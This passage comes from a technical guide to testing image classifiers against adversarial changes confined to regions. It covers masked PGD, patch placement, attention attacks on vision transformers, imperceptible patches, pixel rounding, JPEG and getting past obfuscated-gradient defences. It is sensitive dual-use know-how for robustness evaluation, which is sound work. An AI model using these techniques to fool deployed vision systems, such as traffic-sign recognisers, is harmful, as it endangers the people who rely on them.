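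Most recent work on patches follows the sticker model. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025), for example, defines a patch attack as one with "no bound on pixel magnitude". A success rate from such a study is weak evidence of how often changes of 8 levels in the same area would succeed.

### What a small region can do in the linear picture

In the linear approximation, the maximum effect of a bounded change confined to one region is proportional to the sum of the absolute slopes in that region. A 32 by 32 square contains 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or 1/49 (2.04%). If the slopes are equally steep everywhere, a 4-level change in that square has 1/49 of the effect of a 4-level change across the whole image, so matching the full effect takes a change of 4 × 49 = 196 levels in the square. According to *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*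 (2025), earlier work on ImageNet also used 32-pixel patches.

| Region | Share of the image | 4 levels there equal this many everywhere | Levels needed there to match 4 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 0.51% | 0.02 | 784 |
| 32 × 32 | 2.04% | 0.08 | 196 |
| 84 × 84 | 14.1% | 0.56 | 28 |
| 112 × 112 | 25% | 1 | 16 |

A change of 784 levels is impossible, and a change of 196 is nearly impossible. Only pixel values of 59 or less can rise by 196, and only values of 196 or more can fall by that much.

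Real models can do worse than this estimate because their slopes are not equal. In the four-pixel classifier from the first section, changing every pixel by 2.1 levels brings the score to zero. If the slopes were equal, changing a single pixel would take four times that, or 8.6 levels. But pixel 1 has 36% of the total slope, so 6 levels are enough there, while pixel 3 would need 15. If a 32 by 32 square over a dog's face contains 10% of an image's total slope, changing the square by 40 levels can move the score as much as changing the whole image by 4.

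The slopes also shift as the pixels change, and a large change in one region can make the network more sensitive there. Besides, an attack on a network with standard training rarely needs the full effect of changing every pixel by 4 levels, since these networks usually fail at much smaller budgets.

### Running PGD inside a mask

Masked PGD is ordinary PGD with one addition, a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The mask changes two lines of the algorithm, the random start and the step:

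```
z = x + mask * (random number between -budget and +budget)
z = z + alpha * mask * sign(g)
```

Every other line, including the clipping to `low` and `high`, stays the same.

The network still receives the whole picture, so the gradients inside the region also depend on the pixels around it. The advice on losses, restarts and step sizes for whole-image PGD applies here too. If the attacker may also choose which pixels to change, *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) presents a PGD-like attack for scattered and structured changes, and combines it with a black-box attack to get a more reliable score.

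### Choosing the location

A tester has to decide whether to fix the region's location in advance or search over it. In a search, an image counts as robust only if the attack fails at every location. A 32 by 32 square fits into a 224 by 224 image at 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, so running 100 steps of PGD at each would take 3.7 million backward passes per image. It is faster to compute the gradient at each pixel once, add up the absolute values inside every possible square, and run masked PGD only on the squares with the highest totals.

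Choosing the square by average slope works better on convolutional networks than on vision transformers. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) changed one 16 by 16 pixel square in each of 2,500 ImageNet pictures, with no limit on colour. On ResNet-50, robust accuracy was 31.57% with random squares and 24.00% with squares chosen by slope. On DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, it was 7.41% with random squares and 11.70% with squares chosen by slope, so using slopes was less effective than choosing at random. A tester should therefore include some squares that don't have a high average slope.

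Gu, Tresp and Qin (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, measured how often such unlimited squares succeeded at each position. On ResNet-18, the success rate ranged from 17% in two of the corners to 60% near the centre. The centre remained the most vulnerable position for these convolutional networks even when the main object was in a corner, so vulnerability depends on the network's design as well as the picture. On DeiT-tiny, the rates were similar across the image.

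Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, studied location on a much larger scale, again with unbounded patches. Their dataset, PatchMap, records ResNet-50's labels for ImageNet pictures with ready-made patches from Pintor and colleagues pasted at positions two pixels apart. For a patch designed to make networks see a plate, the success rates were as follows (in %, 2025):

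| Patch size | Share of the image | Random position | Position chosen by a model that outlines objects | Best position for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 4.98% | 39 | 46 | 84 |
| 25 × 25 | 1.25% | 19 | 21 | 79 |

Even at 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, the best position caused an error in 69% of images. Location matters a great deal for these patches, partly because the best position was chosen from thousands tried on each image. The patterns were fixed in advance, whereas masked PGD fits a new change to every position, which should narrow the gap between positions. The study's 110 million runs cover less than 1% of the 19 billion possible combinations of image, patch, size and position, although the paper describes the study as exhaustive.

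### Why one square can sway a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 picture into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a token, a list of numbers. In each layer, attention updates every token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over scores that measure how well two tokens match. Suppose there are 197 tokens (the 196 squares and one that collects the result) with equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.5%. If an attack raises one token's score by 5, its weight rises to 43%, and if it raises the score by 8, the weight rises to 94%. Changing one square, about 0.5% of the picture, can therefore alter what every other token receives. In a convolutional network, a pixel's influence spreads outwards gradually through small filters.

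Gu and colleagues found evidence that attention makes DeiT-small more vulnerable to these changes. An unlimited change to one square fooled it on 61.5% of images when the square lined up with a token, but on only 47.9% when it straddled several tokens. Mixer, which also divides images into squares but has no attention, was fooled on 31.4%, about the same as ResNet-50.

Patch-Fool exploits this by attacking the squares whose tokens receive the most total attention from the other tokens in the fifth layer. It also adds a term to the cross-entropy loss to increase the attention those squares receive. The two goals can conflict, so the method removes the part of the attention gradient that would lower the cross-entropy. On DeiT-B, a larger transformer, adding the attention term this way reduced robust accuracy from 22.12% to 18.95% for one unlimited square. Adding the two losses without removing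 the conflicting part raised it to 63.46%.

The bounded variant clips the change to an L-infinity budget after each update. Fu and colleagues (2022) used it to measure the robust accuracy of standardly trained ImageNet networks, choosing squares by attention on the transformers and by gradient on the ResNets. Four squares cover 2.04% of the image, the same area as one 32 by 32 region, but they need not be adjacent.

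| Network | Squares | Clean | 8 levels | 16 levels | 32 levels | 128 levels | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 76.15 | 51.16 | 43.71 | 35.18 | 24.64 | 24.00 |
| DeiT-S | 1 | 79.53 | 66.83 | 60.62 | 45.83 | 14.50 | 6.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 76.15 | 15.02 | 5.85 | 2.44 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| DeiT-S | 4 | 79.53 | 28.33 | 7.25 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the slope were the same at every pixel, changing four squares by 8 levels would have the same effect as changing the whole image by 0.16 levels. AutoAttack on the whole image with a larger budget, about 0.26 levels, lowered accuracy to 25.42% for ResNet-50 and 51.88% for DeiT-S. The attack on four squares lowered accuracy to 15.02% and 28.33%, so both networks did much worse than the equal-slope estimate predicts.

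Changing one square by 32 levels left ResNet-50 at 35.18% accuracy, more than twice the accuracy left by changing four squares by 8 levels, although the same estimate predicts equal damage. Extra area helped the attack more than extra strength, probably because the network's response to a change in any one place levels off. The table also shows that four squares with no limit did slightly less damage to ResNet-50 than four squares at 128 levels. They should do at least as much, which suggests that the search was imperfect.

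ResNet-50 is weaker than DeiT-S at small budgets and stronger at large ones. Gu and colleagues, however, found a DeiT weaker than a ResNet at a small budget. They changed one square by up to 8/255 (printed as 8/225, presumably a misprint) and fooled ResNet-18 on 2.9% of images and DeiT-tiny on 11.2%. Fu and colleagues' accuracies for the same two designs imply success rates of about 37% and 20% at 8/255. Gu and colleagues trained both networks with the same recipe and tested only images that both classified correctly. Fu and colleagues used published networks that had been trained differently, and they attacked the most sensitive square. The advantage of transformers at small budgets may therefore come more from their training than from their design.

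A transformer's robustness score can also be too high because the attack was unsuitable. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) gives reasons why ordinary gradient attacks may not fully exploit the weakness in attention, and proposes losses that act directly on the matching scores. Resistance to masked PGD with cross-entropy alone is therefore weak evidence that a transformer is robust.

### Limits that follow the texture

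Since texture hides small changes, Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the uniform budget with a separate limit for each colour value:

new value = (1 + λσ) × old value, with λ between −κ and +κ.

For values on a scale from 0 to 1, σ is the square root of the smaller of two standard deviations, one taken over the value and its two horizontal neighbours and the other over the value and its two vertical neighbours. The tester sets κ. The three colours of a pixel share one λ, so the change mostly affects brightness.

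Suppose a value of 120 has horizontal neighbours of 100 and 140 and vertical neighbours of 90 and 150. The smaller standard deviation is 16.3 levels, or 0.064, so σ is 0.253. With κ = 0.4, the value can change by up to 0.4 × 0.253 × 120, or about 12 levels. If all the neighbours are also 120, the value cannot change. It also cannot change along a perfectly vertical or horizontal edge, where a change would stand out.

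In their experiments, the altered pixels were scattered rather than confined to a region. A version of PGD that changed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in CIFAR-10 images, with κ = 0.4, reduced accuracy to 27.6% for a standardly trained network and 50.4% for one trained with L-infinity adversarial training. A tester can apply these limits to a region by using them in place of `low` and `high` in masked PGD. Using the tighter of the old and new limits at each value also keeps the change within a stated L-infinity budget.

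Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, used a similar measure of texture to make patches that people don't notice. To find a location where the network is sensitive and the texture is strong, their method multiplies a map of the areas that supported the correct label by the local texture, adds up the products inside each possible square, and picks the square with the highest total. The loss then pushes the prediction towards a chosen label and away from the correct one, and penalises changes in smooth areas. Each update averages the gradient over the three colour channels, which helps to preserve the hue, and changes bright, textured pixels the most. The only limit on how much a pixel can change is the range of valid pixel values.

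They compared IAP with masked PGD at 16/255 on 1,000 correctly labelled ImageNet pictures. Both changed an 84 by 84 square, and an attack succeeded only if the network labelled the picture "toaster" (success rate in %, 2025):

| Network | Masked PGD, 16 levels | IAP, no size limit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| VGG16 | 96.5 | 99.1 |
| Swin Transformer Tiny | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Swin Transformer Base | 70.5 | 99.4 |

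Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning then compared pairs of original and altered pictures. They identified the altered one in 94.5% of the masked PGD pairs but only 4.2% of the IAP pairs. Seeing the pictures side by side makes changes easier to spot, but this applied to both methods. So limiting a change in one square to 16 levels didn't hide it, while larger changes in the right places could go unnoticed.

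IAP needs a fairly large area. Dutta and Zhang report that its success rate on Swin Transformer Base fell from 99.4% to 72.2% when the square shrank from 14% to 2% of the image.

### Which areas and budgets are informative

A whole-image test at the same budget already allows every change confined to one region, so confining the changes can't lower robust accuracy. The confined test shows whether changing one part of a picture is enough to alter the label, and which part. For example, someone studying a scanner that leaves marks in one corner can test that corner alone. The two kinds of test can also rank models differently. DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 26 points in the whole-image test at about 0.26 levels, but trailed it by 10 when the change was confined to one square at 128 levels.

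For standardly trained networks, Fu and colleagues' results suggest testing changes of up to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels in a region covering 2% of the image. At 32 levels, these networks classify almost no images correctly, so their scores are too similar to compare them.

Adversarially trained networks need much larger budgets. Fu and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-Ti, their smallest transformer, at 4 levels. Whole-image PGD at 0.2 levels lowered its accuracy only from 66.35% to 64.46%. By the equal-slope estimate, about 10 levels in 2% of the image would have the same effect, so accuracy in a confined test at 4 levels would probably be close to clean accuracy. Changing four squares without limit cut the same network's accuracy to 0.72%, so the informative budgets lie in between. A tester could try 16, 32, 64 and 128 levels, or keep the budget at 16 and enlarge the region to a quarter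 of the image. A change of 64 levels can erase a small object, so someone should check that the original label still fits.

Anyone reporting a score from a confined test should give the region's size in pixels and as a share of the image, the number of regions, and the rule for placing them, along with the usual budget, dataset, attack and date. For a transformer, they should also state whether the region lines up with the tokens.

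### Proofs that cover every location

A failed search may have missed the right location. In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) treat the location as an unknown in the proof instead of trying locations one by one. They divide the image into groups of pixels and let an attacker change at most k groups, each by at most ε in the L2 norm. An exact proof is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable for each group. They replace those variables with the single condition that the L2 sizes of the changes in all the groups add up to at most kε. Every change the original rule allows also meets this condition, so a proof that covers all changes meeting the condition also holds under the original rule.

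On a small, adversarially trained MNIST network where one group of four pixels could change, the method verified 91% of 100 test images against a chosen wrong label. Earlier methods verified at most 70%, but they are designed for changes across the whole image, which is harder to guarantee against. On a larger network with standard training, two of those earlier methods verified 84%, and the new one verified 69%. The groups are fixed in advance, so a proof for one group doesn't cover a patch that overlaps two groups.

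Defences against stickers can also prove robustness to small changes within a region, because their guarantees cover any content there. *CertMask* (2025) certifies predictions against squares covering 1% to 3% of an ImageNet image, whatever their content or position. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) used larger squares, 96 pixels wide, and certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of ImageNet samples, depending on the setting.

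One such defence, PatchCleanser, classifies many copies of a picture with different parts hidden. This works only if the network can recognise partly hidden pictures. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trained two networks to do this with traffic signs. Against patches covering 2.4% of the picture, certified accuracy rose from 1.7% to 53.5% for one network and from 4.8% to 60.0% for the other. The guarantee applies only to the full procedure, which runs the network 666 times per picture, and not to a single run of the same network.

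## Saving the result as a real image file

Most attacks compute with decimals. Saving the altered image turns every decimal into a whole level, and that small adjustment can undo the error.

The score of the four-pixel classifier from the first section starts at +0.30 and falls by 0.14 for each level that every pixel moves in its worst direction. Moving every pixel by 2.2 levels therefore lowers the score to −0.008, which is an error. To save the result as an image file, the tester can round each pixel to the nearest level, truncate it (drop the decimals), or round it in whichever direction lowers the score.

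| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Largest change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before saving | 117.8 | 62.2 | 197.8 | 32.2 | 2.2 | −0.008 |
| Nearest level | 118 | 62 | 198 | 32 | 2 | +0.02 |
| Truncated | 117 | 62 | 197 | 32 | 3 | −0.05 |
| Guided by the slope | 117 | 63 | 197 | 33 | 3 | −0.12 |

Rounding to the nearest level restores the correct label. Truncation keeps the error only because it always rounds down, which moves pixels 1 and 3 another 0.8 of a level in the harmful direction. Both files that still cause an error contain a change of 3 levels, the smallest whole-level budget at which this image is misclassified. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) named this mismatch between images with decimal pixel values and their stored versions.

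### Which budgets survive rounding

Rounding to the nearest level never breaks a whole-number budget. Let x be the original value and n the budget, both whole, and let z be the attacked value. Then:

x − n ≤ z ≤ x + n, and therefore

x − n = round(x − n) ≤ round(z) ≤ round(x + n) = x + n.

The second line holds because rounding leaves whole numbers unchanged and never reverses the order of two numbers. Truncation also has both properties, but it can turn a tiny arithmetic error into a change that exceeds the budget. For example, if the original value is 120 and the budget is 4, the lowest allowed value is 116. The calculation may produce 115.99999 instead, which truncation turns into 115, a change of 5 levels.

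The proof fails when the budget isn't a whole number of levels. The common budget of 0.031 equals 7.905 levels, so a pixel value of 120 may move anywhere between 112.095 and 127.905. Rounding those limits to the nearest level gives 112 and 128, which are both 8 levels from the original and so exceed the budget. Truncation gives 112 and 127, which is 8 levels down and 7 up. Only rounding towards the original value respects the limit, and it reduces the budget to 7 levels.

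In April 2026, RobustBench marked seven entries on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard, including TRADES, as using a budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255. The difference is only 0.095 pixel levels, but neighbouring entries also have similar accuracies. TRADES had a robust accuracy of 53.08% under AutoAttack, just ahead of a network tested at the full 8 levels, which had 52.84%. The network of Mądry and colleagues lost 43 points of accuracy over 8 levels, or about 5.4 per level. At that rate, another 0.095 levels would lower TRADES's accuracy by about half a point, enough to put it behind the other network.

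### Why full-budget changes survive and minimal ones often do not

When an attack at 4/255 pushes a value to the edge of its range, the value is already a whole number, so rounding doesn't change it. In the AutoAttack examples counted earlier, 70% of the values on CIFAR-10 were at the edge. An attack that maximises the loss also tends to go well past the point where the label changes. In the four-pixel classifier, rounding to the nearest level moves each pixel by at most half a level, which can raise the score by at most 0.07. The full 4-level change takes the score to −0.26, so an image near that point would still be misclassified after rounding.

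Rounding pixel values to whole levels does little harm if their fractional parts are random. Each value then moves by about 0.29 of a level (root-mean-square), in no consistent direction, so most of the effects cancel. In a linear classifier with 150,528 equally weighted inputs, the combined effect is typically the same as changing every input by 0.0007 of a level, with all the changes pushing the output the same way.

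A minimum-norm attack, by contrast, stops just past the decision boundary, and its changes may be smaller than half a level. Rounding then resets them all to zero. In the four-pixel example, rounding likewise reduces every change, from 2.2 to 2.

Carlini and Wagner ran into this problem in 2016 because their attacks made such small changes. They rounded each result to the nearest level and, where that weakened the attack, searched for a repair by changing one pixel value at a time, and they always found one. In the four-pixel example, lowering pixel 1 from 118 to 117 is enough, giving a score of −0.03. They also noted that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign attack at a budget of 0.1, or about 26 levels.

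They measured all their success rates on rounded images. On ImageNet, their L-infinity attack made Inception v3 misclassify every image, with an average change of 0.004, or about one level. They also claimed that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel was enough to produce any desired label, but their averages don't support this. Flipping the lowest bit changes a value by exactly one level, while the average change was 0.006 (1.5 levels) for a randomly chosen label and 0.01 (2.6 levels) for the least likely one.

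Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, measured the effect on low-distortion attacks. They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often each attack succeeded with an L2 change of at most 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the network's 268,203 input values, that is only about half a level per value (success rate in %):

| Attack | Steps | Decimal values | Whole levels |
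|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 version | 100 | 61 | 0 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 5 × 20 | 23 | 0 |
| DDN | 20 | 95 | 5 |
| DDN | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Boundary projection | 20 | 100 | 96 |

An attack with a zero here may still have found errors. With whole levels, the PGD attack fooled the network on every image, but the average L2 change was 1.85. The last two methods, DDN (decoupling direction and norm) and the paper's own boundary projection, round after every step, so later steps can compensate for the rounding. When Zhang and colleagues rounded boundary projection only at the end, its average change after 20 steps was 1.44. Rounding at every step reduced it to 0.41, and adjusting the length of each step to allow for the rounding reduced it to 0.35.

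Rounding at every step wipes out very small steps. If a sign attack moves each value by a tenth of a level and then rounds, the image never changes. The attack of Kurakin and colleagues avoids this by moving each value one whole level at a time.

### Rounding in the harmful direction

Instead of rounding blindly, a tester can compute the gradient once more and round each value up where the slope of the loss is positive and down where it is negative. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, tested this on Inception v3 with ImageNet images. The figures are the share of adversarial examples that still caused an error, in %:

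| Attack | Nearest level | Truncated | Guided by the gradient | With a second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 96.07 | 96.07 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Iterative sign attack | 86.19 | 90.87 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 24.59 | 82.00 | 96.32 | 97.59 |

Rounding to the nearest level destroyed about three quarters of the Carlini and Wagner examples, although Carlini and Wagner had called the damage slight. The studies used different settings, and Carlini and Wagner also repaired their images. Truncation probably did better for the same reason as in the four-pixel table. A change of −0.1 becomes −1 under truncation but 0 under rounding, so the truncated file contains a larger change than the attack produced.

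Guided rounding stays within a whole-number budget, for the same reason as before. The second stage, which Zhu and colleagues use when the first fails, can exceed it. This stage raises the 20% of values that look most useful to raise by one level, then lowers the 20% that look most useful to lower. It clips only to the range from 0 to 255, so under a budget of 4, a value already at +4 can become +5. Carlini and Wagner's repair can also exceed the budget, so the tester should restrict either method to values that can change by another level and stay within it.

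The rounding method matters much less for attacks built on a surrogate model. The full method raised the success rate by only about 1 percentage point on average across hundreds of combinations of attack and target network.

### Save, reload and check

The safest procedure is to calculate every reported number from the stored files. Wang, Yang and colleagues did this for a system that identifies which AI model generated a picture (*Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, 2026). They attacked it at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, saved each altered picture as an 8-bit PNG file, and recomputed all their scores from the files. All 6,400 files were within budget.

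The procedure applies directly here, even though the system isn't an ordinary image classifier. In the version below, n is the budget in levels, and the attacked image has pixel values from 0 to 1.

```
low    = max(0,   original - n)
high   = min(255, original + n)
stored = clip(round(255 * attacked), low, high)
write stored to an 8-bit PNG file
loaded = read the PNG file
check that the largest |loaded - original| is at most n
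label  = model(loaded / 255)
```

PNG compression is lossless, so reading the file back gives exactly the pixel levels that the tester saved. The check must use signed integers when it subtracts the original levels from the saved ones, because in unsigned 8-bit arithmetic 116 − 120 gives 252. The original's pixel levels must also be whole numbers. Some software produces decimals when it resizes a photograph to 224 by 224. In that case, the tester should save the resized photograph as a PNG and use that file as the original for both the attack and the check.

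If the misclassification disappears when the saved file is reloaded, the tester can try guided rounding or a repair before counting the image as robust. Robust accuracy can be higher for stored files than for decimal inputs, because whole-level changes are only some of the permitted decimal changes. Testers should report which of the two they measured.

Small budgets can still do harm after the image is saved. An attacker who knew everything about the attribution system reduced its AUROC from 0.9999 to 0.3105 by changing pixel values by one level. AUROC is the chance that the system ranks a picture from the right model above a picture from elsewhere, so guessing would score 0.5.

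### Resizing, cropping and JPEG after the attack

Other software may process the file before it reaches the classifier, for example by resizing it. Shrinking a picture to half its width and height replaces each 2 by 2 group of pixels with roughly their average. If the perturbation adds 4 levels to all four pixels, the average also rises by 4, but a fine checkerboard of +4 and −4 averages to zero. If the signs are random, the average typically changes by 2 levels.

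Resizing can also enlarge a change. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, keeps edges sharp by giving some neighbouring pixels negative weights. Halfway between pixels, the weights along each axis are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. If every pixel changes by 4 levels in the direction that matches the sign of its combined weight across both axes, the resized pixel changes by 6.25 levels.

Cropping without resizing removes everything outside the crop and leaves the remaining pixel changes intact. Those changes may still fail to fool the network, because they are now in a different position and the removed part is missing. If the software enlarges the crop to the original size, it also recalculates the remaining pixel values.

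JPEG represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a flat tone to fine detail, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step set for that pattern. At quality 75, the usual brightness table has a step of 8 for the flat tone and up to 61 for fine patterns. Brightening a whole block by 4 levels changes the strength of the flat tone by 32, or four steps, so the change survives rounding. Randomly changing each pixel by plus or minus 4 alters each strength by about 4. In photographs, most of the fine patterns have strengths close to zero, so rounding returns them to zero after such a change.

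JPEG also alters the picture itself. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), the compressed pictures had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of nearly 9 levels. Comparing an attacked JPEG with the uncompressed original is therefore a poor way to check the attack's budget, because the difference includes the changes made by JPEG. The tester should check the limit before compression, and compare the labels of the original and attacked pictures after processing both the same way.

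In the same study, ResNet-50 was less robust to PGD when the pictures had been compressed before the attack. PGD reduced its accuracy from 80.10% to 9.67% on ordinary pictures and from 66.29% to 0.98% on compressed ones. Accuracy after the attack was therefore about 12% of its starting value for ordinary pictures and 1.5% for compressed ones. An attack on already compressed pictures should therefore start from the compressed version.

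If a change fails after JPEG compression, that may only mean the attack wasn't designed to account for JPEG. *Keep It Real* (2025) recounts that Guo and colleagues argued that compressing the input was a very effective defence. Shin and Song then bypassed it entirely, it reports, by making JPEG differentiable so that gradients could pass through it. JPEG's rounding step normally blocks gradients because its slope is zero almost everywhere. One solution is to round as usual when computing the output, but compute the gradient as if rounding changed nothing. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) does this for rounding inside a network. If the crop or size varies at random, the attack can average its gradients over many random draws.

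To see how quickly a change stops working, a tester can use the settings Wang, Yang and colleagues chose for ordinary processing: JPEG quality 90, 75 and 60, and resizing or cropping to 7/8, 6/8 and 5/8 of each side. They did not combine these with attacks, so their results don't show how well adversarial changes survive. The results are still a reason to test the whole chain of steps, because even without an attack, the AUROC of their best variant was 0.98 after one operation, 0.86 after two and 0.64 after three.

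### Does coarser input remove the change?

Reading the input more coarsely can remove some of these small changes, but it can also enlarge others. With 5 bits per colour value, there are 32 bins, each 8 levels wide. Suppose the software replaces every value with the bottom of its bin, so that 120 to 127 all become 120. After a shift of +4, the values from 120 to 123 stay in their bin, but those from 124 to 127 move into the next one and become 128. If values are spread evenly within the bins, half of them lose the change and the other half change by 8 levels.

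| Input | Bin width | Share of values that a shift of +4 alters | Change in those values | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 5 bits | 8 | 50% | 8 | 4 |
| 4 bits | 16 | 25% | 16 | 4 |
| 3 bits | 32 | 12.5% | 32 | 4 |

The average change stays the same however coarse the bins are. So in a large linear classifier, where a value's position within its bin is unrelated to its weight, the attack moves the score about as far as before. The four-pixel classifier does worse because all four of its pixels happen to cross a bin edge. With 5-bit input, the 4-level change lowers its clean score of +0.66 by 1.12, to −0.46.

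Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, point out that small changes can overflow into the high bits of a value. For example, raising 127 by one flips all eight bits, from 01111111 to 10000000. They train a network to respond similarly to a picture and its coarse version, rather than using coarse input as a filter. They also add noise before the coarse rounding to soften the bin edges.

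Rounding the input coarsely helps when few pixel values lie near a bin edge. On the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits, a 4-level change leaves almost every pixel in its bin. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues found that rounding the first layer's outputs to 3 bits reduced the relative difference between clean and attacked images at budgets below about 3 levels, but increased it at larger budgets. That threshold doesn't carry over to rounding the input, because the first layer's outputs are not pixel values.

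Tests on photographs suggest that an attack often survives even coarse rounding of pixel values. *Dithering Defense* (2026) uses dithering, which reduces each colour to a few levels and passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, roughly preserving local averages. With 20 levels, spaced about 13 intensity values apart, the attack kept almost all its effect. With 6 levels, spaced 51 apart, the network usually still chose the wrong label, though with less confidence. The paper reports a narrow range of settings that breaks up the change while keeping the picture recognisable to the network, but these results are for individual images.

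Even a defence that appears to work needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. Addepalli and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues broke defences based on JPEG and reduced bit depth, which had worked mainly by blocking gradients. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (April 2026) still used both as comparison methods, with 3-bit input and JPEG at quality 75. A tester should treat the coarse rounding as part of the model, measure the budget on the 8-bit picture before rounding, and attack the rounding and the classifier together, either with the gradient substitute described above or with a search that uses only the model's outputs. The search should try changes large enough to cross a bin edge. With 5-bit input and a budget of 4 levels, every value away from the ends of the scale can reach exactly one neighbouring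 bin, and some need to move by only one level.

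## Checking that the attack was strong enough

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

In the guide to RobustBench's software, Croce and colleagues test the network of Carmon and colleagues on 50 CIFAR-10 images, 46 of which it labels correctly. With a budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD leaves 29 images correct (58%). Auto-PGD with cross-entropy leaves 27 (54%), and a further run with the DLR loss reduces that to 26 (52%). A tester who stopped at PGD would have missed at least three errors.

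The same network scores 59.53% under the full AutoAttack on the whole test set, even though that attack is stronger. The difference comes from the choice of images. With 50 images, the standard error of the score is about 7 percentage points, compared with half a point for 10,000. A small sample can show that an attack misses errors, but it gives a poor estimate of robust accuracy.

### Gradient masking

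Gradient masking occurs when a network's slopes don't show an attack how to change the pixels, even though some change within the budget would cause an error. Suppose the four-pixel classifier from the first section rounds its score to the nearest 0.1 before choosing a label. The clean score of +0.30 then stays at 0.3 after a tiny change to any pixel. Every slope is therefore zero, and PGD starting from the original image never moves, whatever the budget.

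The rounding has not made the image safer. The 4-level change from the first section still lowers the score to −0.26, which rounds to −0.3. A tester can find that change without slopes by raising and lowering each pixel by 4 levels and comparing the rounded scores. For pixel 1, the score is 0.5 after raising and 0.1 after lowering, so the attack should lower it. Eight queries give the right direction for all four pixels. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* about a full network that rounds its logits very finely.

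Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of masking in defences.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step such as rounding, or because its arithmetic is unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or 7.9 levels. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the output but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradients. This method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), is the general form of the gradient substitute for JPEG rounding. It lowered accuracy to 30%, below the 47% they report for adversarial training without the encoding. The developers' own results had already suggested that their white-box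 attack was too weak, because a black-box test using adversarial examples from another network cut accuracy further, to 67%.

**Stochastic gradients** come from networks that make random choices on each run, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. One defence resized and padded each ImageNet picture at random. Under its developers' strongest attack, the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally got right, and they dismissed an attack over more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step (expectation over transformation). With a budget of 7.9 levels, their attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted it as successful only if the network got the image wrong 10 times out of 10.

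**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise in very long computations because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the stages together. If each stage multiplies the slope by 0.9, about 0.003% of it remains after 100 stages. PixelDefend has this problem because it uses a generative model to make a picture more probable before classifying it. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% under pixel changes of up to 7.9 levels, and BPDA reduced that to 9%.

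Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers' new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. The other two, one of which was the method of Mądry and colleagues, used adversarial training, and the tests did not refute their claimed robustness.

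### When one attack in the battery fails

AutoAttack's mix of gradient attacks and Square Attack reduces the risk from masking. Results from July 2026 in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* show why a tester should not rely on either kind alone. The study tested networks that recognise celebrities in FaceScrub, a set of face photographs. Two of them used defences called MID and NegLS, which aim to stop an attacker from reconstructing the training photographs and make no claim to resist adversarial examples. The table gives robust accuracy in % for three ResNet-152 networks on 1,024 images, at a budget of 0.031:

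| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| MID | 95.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 16.9 | 88.8 | 0 |
| NegLS | 90.6 | 78.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

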